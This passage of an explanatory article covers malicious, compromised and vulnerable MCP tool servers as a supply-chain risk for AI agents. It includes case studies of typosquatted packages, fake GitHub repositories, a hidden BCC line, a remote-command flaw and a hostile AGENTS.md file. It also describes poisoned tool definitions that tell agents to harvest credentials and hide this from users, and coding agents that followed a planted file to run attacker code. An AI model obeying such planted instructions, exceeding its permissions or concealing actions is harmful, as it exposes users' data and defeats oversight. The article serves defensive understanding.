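# Third-party tool providers as a supply-chain risk for AI agents: malicious and compromised MCP servers

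## What does an agent hand over when it connects to an outside tool provider?

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, querying a database or sending a message. The model itself only produces text, so to act it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model writes a request for them. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does, rarely writes all of the agent's tools. Software companies, open-source volunteers and lone developers supply many of them, and often host and update them as well. These tool providers are suppliers that the deployer neither employs nor controls. An attack that reaches a victim through one of its suppliers is called a supply-chain attack.

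Agents commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls budgets and membership, while the protocol's maintainers still make technical decisions, according to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2025).

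Use of MCP has grown quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, reported more than 700 million downloads of MCP development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number is a better guide to growth than to how many people use MCP. The current version of the specification, 2026-07-28, is named for its release date. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, scheduled the next version for 30 March 2027.

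### An invoice, from request to email

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a coding assistant or a chat application. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a connector inside the host, which creates a separate one for each server. In an example from MCP's *Architecture overview*, the code editor Visual Studio Code opens one client for the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another for a server that reads files on the user's disk. Sentry's server is remote because it runs on Sentry's own platform, and the file server is local because it runs on the user's machine.

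Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find a customer's latest invoice and email it to the customer's bookkeeper. The agent is connected to two servers. An accounting company runs one remotely. The other is an independent developer's small email package, which the manager has installed on a laptop.

1. The host starts the email server as a program on the laptop and exchanges messages with it directly. It reaches the accounting server over the internet, with an access token that the manager obtained by logging in. Earlier versions of MCP began with a handshake and kept a session open. Under the July 2026 version each request stands alone and carries its own protocol version and client details, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained on its release.
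2. Each client requests its server's list of tools. The reply holds a tool definition for every tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a format for the inputs. The accounting server offers `find_invoice`, and the email server offers `send_email`.
3. The host merges the definitions from both servers into one list and places it before the model, along with the manager's request. The model picks a tool by reading the descriptions, and usually has little else to go on.
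4. The model writes a call to `find_invoice` with the customer's name. The host routes the call to the accounting server, which looks up the invoice and returns it as text.
5. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model finds the bookkeeper's address in it and writes a second call, to `send_email`, with the address, a short message and the invoice. The host may show all this to the manager for approval. The email server sends the message and returns a confirmation, which the model also reads.

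To limit what each server sees, the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps the full conversation with the host and specifies that servers should not be able to "see into" one another. In the example, the two servers never exchanged a message, but the model read the invoice from one and copied it to the other. Separate connections do little to prevent this because they all end at the same model.

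### Four things the deployer hands over

Only local servers get permission to run code on the user's machine. The email package is an ordinary program that starts with the same rights as the application that launched it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, a security study of MCP servers, notes that local servers run under the user's identity and inherit the user's files and process environment (the values a program receives when it starts, which often include secret keys). The email server could therefore read the manager's tax folder, even though none of its tools is described as using files. It could do so without the model calling it, because its code runs as soon as the host launches it.

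A remote server's code stays on the provider's machines, and the server can run commands on the laptop only through a flaw in the host. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one such flaw. Some hosts use the system's command line to open a login address supplied by the server, so a malicious server can craft an address that runs commands. A local server needs no such flaw, because the user installed it to run code on the laptop.

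Local and remote servers both receive the data in the calls made to them. In the example, the accounting company learns a customer's name, which it already had, while the email package receives the entire invoice. MCP limits a server to the inputs of its own calls, but the model fills in those inputs, guided by the format the server supplied. A server may also answer a call with a form for the user to complete. The NSA warns that a client can share information too freely with servers that are unrelated to each other. Data sent to a remote server leaves the deployer's machines immediately. A local server can keep the data on the laptop, but an email tool needs a network connection, which the package's author can use for other purposes.

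Both servers also receive credentials. The accounting server accepts the manager's token, and the email package needs a password or key for the mail account. A local server may also find keys on the disk that nobody meant to give it. The more access a credential grants, the more damage it allows. In the NSA's example, users of the server for the code-hosting site GitHub grant it blanket access to act on their behalf, which may let it read and write to all their repositories, including private ones.

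MCP launched without an authorization framework, and later versions added one (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). Since June 2025, clients have had to state which server a token is for, so that a hostile server cannot obtain tokens meant for other services. The Model Context Protocol guidance also forbids servers to accept tokens that were not issued for them. These rules do not limit what a provider does with a token it received properly, and authorization itself is still optional.

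Finally, the agent lets every server, wherever it runs, add text to the model's input. The server's tool definitions can enter that input before the first call, and its results enter after each call. A server can therefore supply text to the model even if the model never uses any of its tools.

| What the deployer hands over | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run code | Yes, with the user's rights unless a sandbox restricts them | No, the code runs on the provider's machines |
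| Data in each call | Yes | Yes, and it leaves the deployer's machines at once |
| Credentials | Those the user supplies, plus any the program can find | Those the user supplies |
| A place in the text the model reads | Yes | Yes |

### How a tool differs from a software library

For decades, programmers have used software libraries, which are packages of strangers' code that run with the rights of the program they are added to. A local MCP server carries the same danger and is often distributed the same way. Padilla compares MCP today to the early years of npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages: fast growth, many packages with a single author, little security review and no standard channel for reporting flaws.

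The comparison with a software library applies to a tool provider's code but not to its text. A programmer decides in advance where a program calls a library and what data it passes, and anyone can check those decisions in the source code. With MCP, the model makes them during each task. It reads tool descriptions to choose its next step, so a misleading description can change what the agent does, whereas misleading library documentation has no effect on a program that imports the library.

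A deployer can keep an old copy of a library or local server for years, but the provider of a remote server can replace its code and descriptions at any time, with nothing for the deployer to install. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, says that the list of tools may change over time and that notices of changes go to clients that have subscribed to them. The NSA points out that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without further approval.

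### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That sequence includes the deployer's standing instructions, the manager's request, the tool definitions and the text of the invoice. Hosts label the parts by origin, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and the model learned how to treat them from examples, so unusual or clever wording can make it disregard them.

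Databases once had a similar weakness. In an attack known as SQL injection, an attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and the database would execute it. The fix was to send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. The language models in general use have no separate channel for text that should not be treated as instructions.

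It is also hard to specify what a perfect filter would remove. Agents are useful because they act on what they read. If the invoice contains the line "send copies to our bookkeeper" and an address, the manager wants the agent to use it. A line asking for copies of every other customer's invoice could appear in the same field with the same grammar. A filter would have to distinguish the two by what the manager intended, which the invoice doesn't record.

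Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists the failure to distinguish input from instruction as a threat category. Padilla traces several kinds of vulnerability to agents reading tool descriptions as trusted context. An injection in a tool description is called tool poisoning. Prompt injection does not require a hostile provider. The customer could write a malicious instruction into a note on the invoice, and an honest accounting server would deliver it word for word.

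### What the specification requires on trust

Servers may attach annotations to their tools, for instance that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy data. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it is up to hosts and deployers to judge which servers deserve trust. Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed in a March post that every annotation is a hint, with no guarantee that it describes the tool faithfully. A host that skips the approval step for tools marked as read-only therefore relies on the provider to label them accurately.

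The specification is less strict about human control. It says there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse a tool call, which in its vocabulary is a recommendation. A draft overview of the July version, by Model Context Protocol, says that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any of them. However, this "must" is in lower case, and under the document's own convention only capitalised key words carry their defined meanings. The overview also says that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. Deployers can therefore run MCP as specified whether they approve every call by hand or none.

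### Malicious, compromised and vulnerable providers

The author of a malicious server built it to work against its users. A compromised server was legitimate until someone else gained control of it, perhaps by stealing the developer's password or breaking into the machine that hosts it. An agent faces the same danger from either kind of hostile server, but a compromised one may have worked well for years, and users who approved it long ago may have no reason to check it again.

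A vulnerable server has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, though its provider means no harm. Many such servers will never be exploited. Some of the internet-facing servers that Padilla tested in July 2026 were open to SQL injection. An attacker who finds such a flaw may be able to read the provider's data or, in bad cases, take over the server, which then counts as compromised.

The manager's email package could fall under any of these headings. Its author may have written it to copy every outgoing message to a private address. A thief may have used the author's account to publish an altered version last night. Or the author may be honest but careless, and the package may accept commands from any web page open on the laptop. Reading the code before installation could reveal the secret copying and perhaps the careless flaw, but last month's review would have missed the thief's version.

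## How does a hostile server end up connected to an agent?

A host connects to the servers listed in its configuration, which is usually a text file or a settings page. The entry for a local server holds the command that starts it, and the entry for a remote server holds a web address. An attacker can therefore try to get a new entry into the configuration, or to change the program or remote server that an existing entry points to.

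Users write many of these entries themselves, often by copying a few lines from a project's README. Colleagues can also add entries to a shared project, and so can web links, imported settings and the agent itself. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of known flaws in MCP software, recommends that hosts ask for explicit approval of any change that comes from a link, an import or a background search for servers, because such changes effectively determine which servers the agent trusts.

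### Lookalike names

The office manager in the invoice example installed an email package by name. Public package registries let people publish under almost any unclaimed name, so an attacker can pick one that is a letter away from a popular package's name or one that looks official. The JavaScript registry npm lets an organisation reserve a prefix for its own packages, so only the MCP project can publish names that begin with `@modelcontextprotocol/`. But anyone can take a similar name without the prefix.

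According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, an attacker published `mcp-server-github` on npm to catch people who wanted the official MCP server for GitHub, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. During installation, npm runs a script in the package that sends out the computer's name and the current folder's path, even if the user never connects the package to an MCP host.

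Agents install packages by name too. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reported that coding agents install discontinued MCP servers that appear in their training data, with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. These servers are vulnerable rather than hostile, but training data doesn't show who controls a package name today.

### Manipulated search results

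People who don't have a particular server in mind search for one. They tend to judge a project by its search ranking, GitHub stars (similar to likes), contributors and recent activity, all of which an attacker can fake.

The malware group SmartLoader spread malware through a copy of a genuine MCP server for Oura, a company that makes a health-tracking ring. According to Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*, the group ran a set of fake GitHub accounts that copied one another's projects so that each account looked established. It then published the infected copy, left out the original author, and submitted it to public MCP registries, where developers searching for an Oura tool could find it. Straiker, a security firm that analysed the malware, says victims could also find it through GitHub search and community recommendations.

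Increasingly, agents search for servers themselves. When the browser company Island tested Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT, all three surfaced malicious repositories from a SmartLoader campaign without being given a link. A person might wonder why a new project has hundreds of stars and no discussion, but an agent that treats stars as evidence of quality passes the attacker's claim on to its user as a recommendation.

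### MIOU: fake tools for crypto traders

The security firm Apiiro documented this route in a report on an operation it calls MIOU, which had 36 live repositories on GitHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) dates the report to 26 November 2026.

Two of its MCP servers were disguised as tools for Lighter and Aster, crypto exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. The servers offered checks of a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility for the giveaways. The disguise was well chosen because anyone who wanted such a tool probably had a crypto wallet on the same computer.

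Apiiro ran 54 searches that a developer might use on GitHub, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). The operators had inflated the usual signs of popularity. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 (93%) looked like accounts created in batches. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look active.

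After that, the attack ran as follows:

1. The user copies the repository to a Windows computer and adds the server to the configuration of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline, as the README instructs.
2. The host starts the server. The program's main function immediately launches a hidden background task.
3. The task downloads an encrypted payload. In Apiiro's isolated test this took about 18 seconds on the first start and about 7 seconds on a later one.
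4. The payload installs a program that steals data and another that watches the clipboard. When the user copies a crypto address in order to send money, the second program swaps it for one of 23 addresses that belong to the attackers.

The attack happened before the agent's first tool call, so asking the user to approve each call, as many hosts do, would not have stopped it. The attack required no prompt injection or flaw in the agent. Scanners that check registry packages would have missed it because the code came straight from a repository.

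The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets, according to Apiiro. The first payments arrived in February. Users of the fake servers may have lost more or less than this total. Some of the payments may have nothing to do with MCP, because an earlier campaign spread the same data-stealing program by other means. The total also leaves out three more wallets that someone emptied within three minutes of their receiving just enough to cover transaction fees, which Apiiro took as a sign that the attackers held the keys. Apiiro did not publish a number of victims.

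### Do registries and users notice?

For *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a weather server with a single tool whose name and description looked harmless. The server's file began with a harmless function, but the tool ran a different one, whose name was the same except for one missing letter. The team hid that function far down the file behind blank lines. In the README, they disclosed that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how.

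The team submitted the server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, which together listed about 25,000 servers in June 2025. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". For ethical reasons the hidden function did nothing harmful, so a scanner looking for harmful code had nothing to find. In that respect the server was easier to get accepted than a harmful one would be. But apparently nobody read the README, which would have led an attentive person to reject the server.

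The three registries did not hold the code. They asked for a name and a GitHub address and linked to the project there, so its owner could change the code after any check. There is little sign that registries have improved since then. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, October 2026) presented a review in which the security firm OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers.

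For the user study, Song and colleagues built an imitation registry with 13 servers, four of them malicious, and recruited 20 people. Most were developers, researchers or students in software or AI, and six had a security role.

The participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without knowing that any were malicious. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 people (75%) picked at least one malicious one. This is close to chance, since three servers drawn at random from the 13 would include a malicious one 71% of the time. The comparison is rough because one of the malicious servers offered weather information, an obvious choice for a travel planner. One participant said that the servers' functions mattered most to them.

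The researchers then told the participants that four of the 13 were malicious and asked them to find those four. One person found all four and eight found none. The group made 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80. The six people with a security role did better, finding 2.2 of the four on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 14. Most participants checked the source code for file access, outside connections and disguised code, which is sensible for an ordinary program but can miss an attack in a tool's description.

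Twenty people recruited through mailing lists and acquaintances cannot give a reliable rate for users in general. The participants also knew that the site was a simulation, so they had less reason to be careful than someone installing a server on their own laptop. On the other hand, they knew far more about software than the office manager does. In interviews, at least 14 of the 20 said that ratings, verification badges and similar signs made them more trusting, which helps explain why MIOU's operators used fake stars.

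### What installation guides teach

Some users follow a tutorial and never see a registry. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% instruct the reader to run a server directly from a GitHub address with npx, without checking that the code is what its author published. The npx command downloads a package and starts it in one step, so readers learn to run a stranger's code before looking at it. They also bypass any check a registry might have made.

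The same survey lists four ways in which malicious servers reach users: lookalike names (34%), compromise of a component that a popular server depends on (28%), tutorials and documentation that point to malicious repositories (23%), and poorly vetted marketplaces for code-editor extensions (15%). These percentages shouldn't be read as shares of real attacks, because the survey drew on installation guides, which don't record attacks. Maloyan and Namiot also don't explain how they selected the guides or what the percentages count. Deployers can use the list of routes, but the ranking gives them very little basis for deciding where to focus their effort.

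### Proposed changes to a project's configuration

Programming teams often keep the agent's configuration file in the same repository as their code, so that everyone's agent has the same tools. Anyone who can change that file can offer a new server to the whole team. Google Cloud warns that a malicious configuration file in a repository can expose local commands, sensitive data and untrusted MCP servers to a coding agent.

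On GitHub, a stranger can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and merge if they accept it. Maintainers can easily approve an entry for a remote MCP server without much scrutiny, because it is only a few lines with a name and an address. The server's code is hosted elsewhere, and they may be unable to read it.

Automatic checks can also miss MCP servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that projects have no standard file for listing them. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the repositories that use a configuration file, so a scanner that looks only for that name would miss most of these repositories.

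Somebody tried this route on a larger scale on the evening of 10 August 2026. *Deadbugz*, a report for the firm Pillar Security (Fogel, 2026), traced 23 pull requests to a single GitHub account, which had opened them within 74 minutes. The requests targeted unrelated projects for AI, MCP and developer tools. Seventeen added a remote server called `productivity-suite`, which offered text formatting and summarising. Two proposed the server for directories or lists. The other four added entries that would make the host run a hidden file in the user's home folder. A pull request can only change files in the project, so these entries would have worked only if the hidden file had reached the computer some other way.

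When Pillar reviewed the 23 pull requests, 19 were closed and four were still open. None had been merged through GitHub's merge function. A maintainer could still have copied a change in by hand, but Fogel reported no victims. The person who opens a request can also close it, so the 19 closures don't show how many maintainers spotted the danger.

In the Deadbugz case, someone built a working hostile server and offered it to 23 projects, about one every three minutes. There is no evidence that anyone's agent connected to it as a result. But the attempt took very little effort, and one careless merge in a popular project could have exposed many developers to the server.

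### Files that make an agent change its own configuration

Coding agents look for instruction files when they start work in a folder. A common one is `AGENTS.md`, a plain text file in which programmers explain how to build and test their project. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, and Google Cloud notes that it may do so as a first step in its task, even if the developer has never reviewed them.

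Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a hostile `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it made the coding agent rewrite its own configuration. Coding agents also keep their list of MCP servers there, so an agent that makes such changes can register a hostile server its user has never heard of.

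Forever Security, which sells protection for such agents, found the file because its software stopped the agent from installing a known malicious package. No hostile code ran on the customer's computer. The firm then gave the original file to OpenAI's Codex on an isolated virtual machine, and Codex followed its instructions, downloading and running the attacker's program. A version of the attack also worked on Anthropic's Claude Code.

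Nobody knew where the file on the customer's computer had come from, but a website could plausibly have delivered it. A web page can make a browser save a file to the Downloads folder without prompting the user, and whoever controls the page chooses the file's name and contents. Forever Security demonstrated this with its own page.

The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. The firm reports that about half of its customers do this, but elsewhere in the same article it says that half of companies have employees who use these assistants at all. If the second description is correct, the exposed group would be smaller.

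A host could let an agent follow the instruction file in its folder and still require the user's approval for every server the agent adds to its own list. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* recommends such approval for other automatic changes. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the file is working as designed. That is true of reading the file, but it doesn't mean the agent must be free to edit its list of servers.

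### Changes to a server already approved

In the remaining route, called a rug pull, the server is already connected. The provider, or an attacker who has taken over the provider's account, makes a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. If the server is remote, the provider only has to change what runs on its own machines.

A local server can become hostile through an update if the command in its configuration does not specify a version. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to fix the version they have inspected, because an npx command without a version runs whatever the author has published that day, including releases the user has never inspected. In 2025, an update to postmark-mcp, a counterfeit email package, began secretly copying its users' outgoing mail.

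Even pinning a server to one version may not be enough. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that a server can load part of its code from the internet while it runs. The server's behaviour can then change while the package on the user's disk stays the same.

An attacker may not have to break into a server to take over its address. OX found expired domains among the addresses of publicly listed servers. Once a domain expires, someone else can register it and answer every agent still configured with the old address.

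The Deadbugz server changed its behavior based on how many tool calls each client had made. Its two tools worked normally for the first three calls. After that, the server sent different tool definitions and prompts, with instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user. Fogel triggered the switch on the live server with harmless requests and found the same logic in its published source code.

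Nobody had to update the server for this to happen, since both sets of definitions were in the code from the start. A reviewer who connected, tried each tool once and disconnected would have seen only the harmless set. The trick fails if the host keeps its first copy of the tool list, because the new definitions take effect only when the host asks for the list again. The server therefore declared that its list could change, which lets compatible hosts refresh it.

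Users are unlikely to notice such a change. According to *MCP-38*, the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes hosts that display only a server's name, its connection status and an on/off toggle. When these hosts restart a connection, they fetch the latest tool descriptions, but the user sees the same name and toggle as before. Fogel recommends that hosts keep a fingerprint of each approved definition and ask the user to approve the definition again if it changes.

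Users may not read the second request any more closely than the first. In interviews by Song and colleagues, nine of the 20 participants said they stop examining warnings and permission requests after the first few uses. One of the nine, the only participant who had found all four malicious servers, said that after a couple of checks they "just approve everything by default".

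## What can a hostile server do with its own code and the data it receives?

A hostile server can do serious harm without deceiving the model, because its code can directly use the access the deployer granted when connecting the server. Even a model that recognised every prompt injection could not prevent this, since its context contains only the tool's definition, the call it wrote and the result, not the server's code.

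### Code that runs at launch

Some packages attack even before launch. Like the fake GitHub server, `mcp-server-postgres`, the lookalike package in OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), did so during installation.

Once a local server is in the configuration, most hosts run its code each time they start, without asking again, according to *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The startup code could plant a backdoor, mine cryptocurrency or, as in the MIOU operation, download a program that steals data. It could also open the server to other computers on the same network. If one of the server's tools reads files, someone else on that network could then use it to read them.

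Users usually copy the launch command from the provider's instructions, and that command can grant more access than the server needs. Docker runs programs in containers that normally keep them away from most of the computer's files. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the provider's command starts the server in a container, but one of its options gives the container access to the whole disk. A user who knows Docker as a safety measure might find the command reassuring.

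*How Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution*, an advisory from the security firm Cantina, lists what a launched server may be able to reach on a programmer's computer, including source code, cloud credentials, browser sessions and the keys used to log in to other machines. Removing the server doesn't cancel keys it has already copied, so the owner has to replace each one, and may not know which ones the server could read.

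### postmark-mcp: one added line

Companies use the email service Postmark to send messages such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had put the code of its own MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was still free there. The attack then went as follows:

1. A developer copied Postmark's code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the attack, the developer apparently used a real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub.
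2. Some fifteen versions, up to 1.0.15, worked as advertised.
3. On 17 September 2025, the developer released version 1.0.16 with one added line of code. The line put an extra address in the blind-copy field of every email the tool sent. The address seemed to belong to another of the developer's projects.
4. When a user asked an agent to send an email, the model called the tool with the recipient and the message. The tool added the hidden recipient, sent the email and reported success.
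5. Koi's software flagged the new version. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. That did nothing to the copies already on users' machines, which could go on copying mail.

The extra address appeared in neither the tool's definition nor its result, so the model could not notice it. A user who checked every call before approving it would have seen the right recipient and text, because the tool added the address after approval. Recipients could not see the address either, because email programs hide blind copies. It could still leave a trace in the sender's email logs, which Postmark advised users to check.

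Koi's account and the press report give different impressions of the scale:

| | Koi | The Hacker News |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 1,500 a week | 1,643 in total |
| Period before the harmful version | Implies months of trusted use | Two days, from a first upload on 15 September |
| Users affected | About 300 organisations, as a guess | No estimate |

The figures of 1,643 downloads and 1,500 downloads a week may both be right. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in the public database, dates from 26 September, only 11 days after the reported first upload, so most of the 1,643 downloads could have fallen within a single week. In that case, 1,500 a week was not a steady rate, and no user had been using the package for months.

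Koi arrived at its figure of 300 organisations by assuming that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. It also assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi called this a "guestimate". The real number could be much lower, because npm's download counts include automated copying and scanning of new releases, and this package had more than fifteen releases in a few days. *postmark-mcp*, a record of the package by the security firm ReversingLabs, lists no other packages that depended on it.

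The theft mechanism is well established. Koi found the added line, and OSV's entry confirms that the package sent out copies of emails from version 1.0.16 onward. Postmark confirms that it had no part in the package. About nine days passed between the harmful release and OSV's entry. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim or counted the stolen emails.

The developer's motive is also unknown. Koi wondered whether an honest developer had turned on users who trusted the tool. If The Hacker News's dates are right, it seems more likely that the developer planned to steal email from the start, since the tool was clean for only two days.

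### Extra actions and false results

A tool can do what the user asked and also do something else, as `postmark-mcp` did. It can keep a copy of the inputs, change files unrelated to the task, or use the account it was given for the attacker's purposes. In the version of MCP that Zhao and colleagues studied, a server could also ask the host to generate text with the user's model. One of their examples is a poem generator that uses this feature to write advertising copy for the attacker at the user's expense.

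A hostile server can also misuse the forms that MCP lets it show the user. Zhao and colleagues imagine a restaurant-booking tool that offers a free meal and asks for a government ID number to claim it. This trick targets the user directly and doesn't involve the model's judgment.

False results may be harder to notice than extra actions. Suppose the accounting server in the invoice example returned the correct invoice but replaced the bank account number with the attacker's. The agent would email the invoice to the bookkeeper, exactly as the manager asked, and the bookkeeper might pay the attacker. The model could catch the change only by comparing the number with another source, but the manager connected the accounting server because it was the source for invoices.

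The server can do this without giving the model any instructions, so a filter that searches results for instructions would not catch it. The server can also be truthful most of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe an investment tool that gives sound analysis until one day it urges the user to buy a particular stock. They argue that people may believe such advice more readily from an AI model than from an unknown website.

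### mcp-remote: commands from a remote server

The widely used connector mcp-remote had the login-address flaw mentioned earlier, which lets a remote server run commands on the user's computer. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-6514.

Many early hosts could connect only to local servers. mcp-remote ran on the user's machine like a local server and passed messages to and from a remote one. The attack used its login procedure:

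1. The user adds the remote server's address to the host's configuration, with a command that starts mcp-remote.
2. mcp-remote contacts the server, which replies that the user has to log in.
3. mcp-remote asks for the address of the login page. The hostile server returns an address with a command hidden in it.
4. mcp-remote tries to open the address in a browser. On Windows it does this through PowerShell, a program that runs commands, and PowerShell runs the hidden one.

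All this happens before the user logs in and before the model sees any tools. On Windows, JFrog could run any command. On macOS and Linux, it could start programs but had less control over what they did. If the connection is unencrypted, an attacker on the same network can carry out the same attack by replacing an honest server's reply.

The flaw affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. Users who had pinned an affected version would have kept the flaw until they changed the pinned version. PolicyLayer's *Compromised MCP server package*, a security vendor's reference page, reports more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote, but that figure doesn't measure how many people connected to an untrusted server.

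GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" and recorded no exploitation. CISA made the assessment on 9 July 2025, the day the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover any later exploitation.

Zhao and colleagues describe other ways a server can attack a host. It can send images built to exploit errors in the software that displays them, though these work only if the host's software has such an error. It can also flood the host with oversized messages that slow it down or crash it.

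### Is the way hosts start local servers a flaw?

Most developers use MCP's official development kits to run the command in a local server's configuration entry. The kits start the program and exchange messages with it through stdio (standard input/output). In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a critical, systemic vulnerability, but Anthropic considers it intended behaviour.

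The kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, they report an error, but only after it has run. This matters little when users write the command for their own computers, but OX was concerned with products that let somebody else supply the command.

One such product was LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. OX Security found more than 915 installations publicly reachable over the internet. An attacker could obtain a session token without logging in, submit a configuration entry and take over the machine. OX also ran commands on six companies' live platforms. One was Letta, whose website let users add only remote servers, but its systems accepted an entry for a local server when OX altered the request.

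OX's best evidence for changing the kits comes from Flowise, another product for building agents. Flowise knew about the danger, so it permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past both checks in one step because the permitted list included npx, which can run other commands. Thousands of other teams will probably do no better than one that anticipated the problem. "Developers are not security engineers," OX's researchers wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

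OX therefore wanted Anthropic to fix the problem once, in the kits. The kits could accept only commands from a list the developer had set in advance, or refuse to run arbitrary commands until the developer switched on a setting marked as unsafe. Products built on the kits would inherit the protection.

Anthropic declined. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post by the developer of a rival product, quotes Anthropic's reply that the design is "a secure default". According to ITPro, Anthropic also said the user has to approve the change to the configuration file.

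The best argument for Anthropic's position is in the security policy of the Model Context Protocol project. A malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", so the kits can't protect the host's machine from it. The kits are meant to start a program that the user has chosen, and they can't distinguish a useful program from a hostile one. Checking that the program is an MCP server wouldn't help much either, since `postmark-mcp` was a real MCP server and would have passed.

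Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of the security firm ARMO, adds in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* that programmers' tools have worked this way for years. Jupyter, which is popular with data scientists, has launched commands from configuration files since about 2015. Visual Studio Code can run a command from a project's files without approval when someone opens the folder in a development container. Hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor at least ask the user to approve each server. Hirschberg accepts that OX found real flaws in individual products but rejects the idea that MCP is unusually dangerous.

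He also concedes that all these tools assume a person looks at a configuration file before the software acts on it, but an AI agent can edit the file itself, as in the `AGENTS.md` attack. OX demonstrated this in the code editor Windsurf, where a hostile web page led the agent to add a server and run its command without further action by the user.

For products like LangFlow, OX has the better case. Anthropic's point about user approval doesn't fit an attack in which the attacker submits the command and the machine's owner sees nothing. A setting marked as unsafe would add one line to developers' code and warn them of the danger. The warning wouldn't ensure that they handled the danger well, as Flowise's case shows, but some would probably decide not to accept commands from strangers.

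Anthropic's argument is stronger when the user has chosen to install a hostile provider's server. A list of permitted commands would have to include npx or something like it, because people start many servers that way, and npx runs hostile packages as easily as legitimate ones. OX's own trick against Flowise shows that such lists are weak.

OX cites more than 150 million downloads and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. These figures cover both situations. The downloads include copies in products where only the user can set the command, so they are a poor measure of how many machines a stranger could take over.

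Both sides leave much of the work to hosts. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledged in a proposal that hosts with one-click installation could run commands the user had never seen. Cantina reports that the resulting rule requires such hosts to show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval. Cursor fixed a related flaw by stopping its agent from writing to MCP configuration files without approval. Anthropic did not change the kits, but updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio servers.

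### How often twelve kinds of attack worked

Zhao and colleagues divided attacks by hostile servers into twelve classes, according to the part of the server that carries the attack. Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are files or other data for the conversation, and prompts, which are ready-made requests that the user can select. All three have a description, code and an output, any of which an attacker can misuse.

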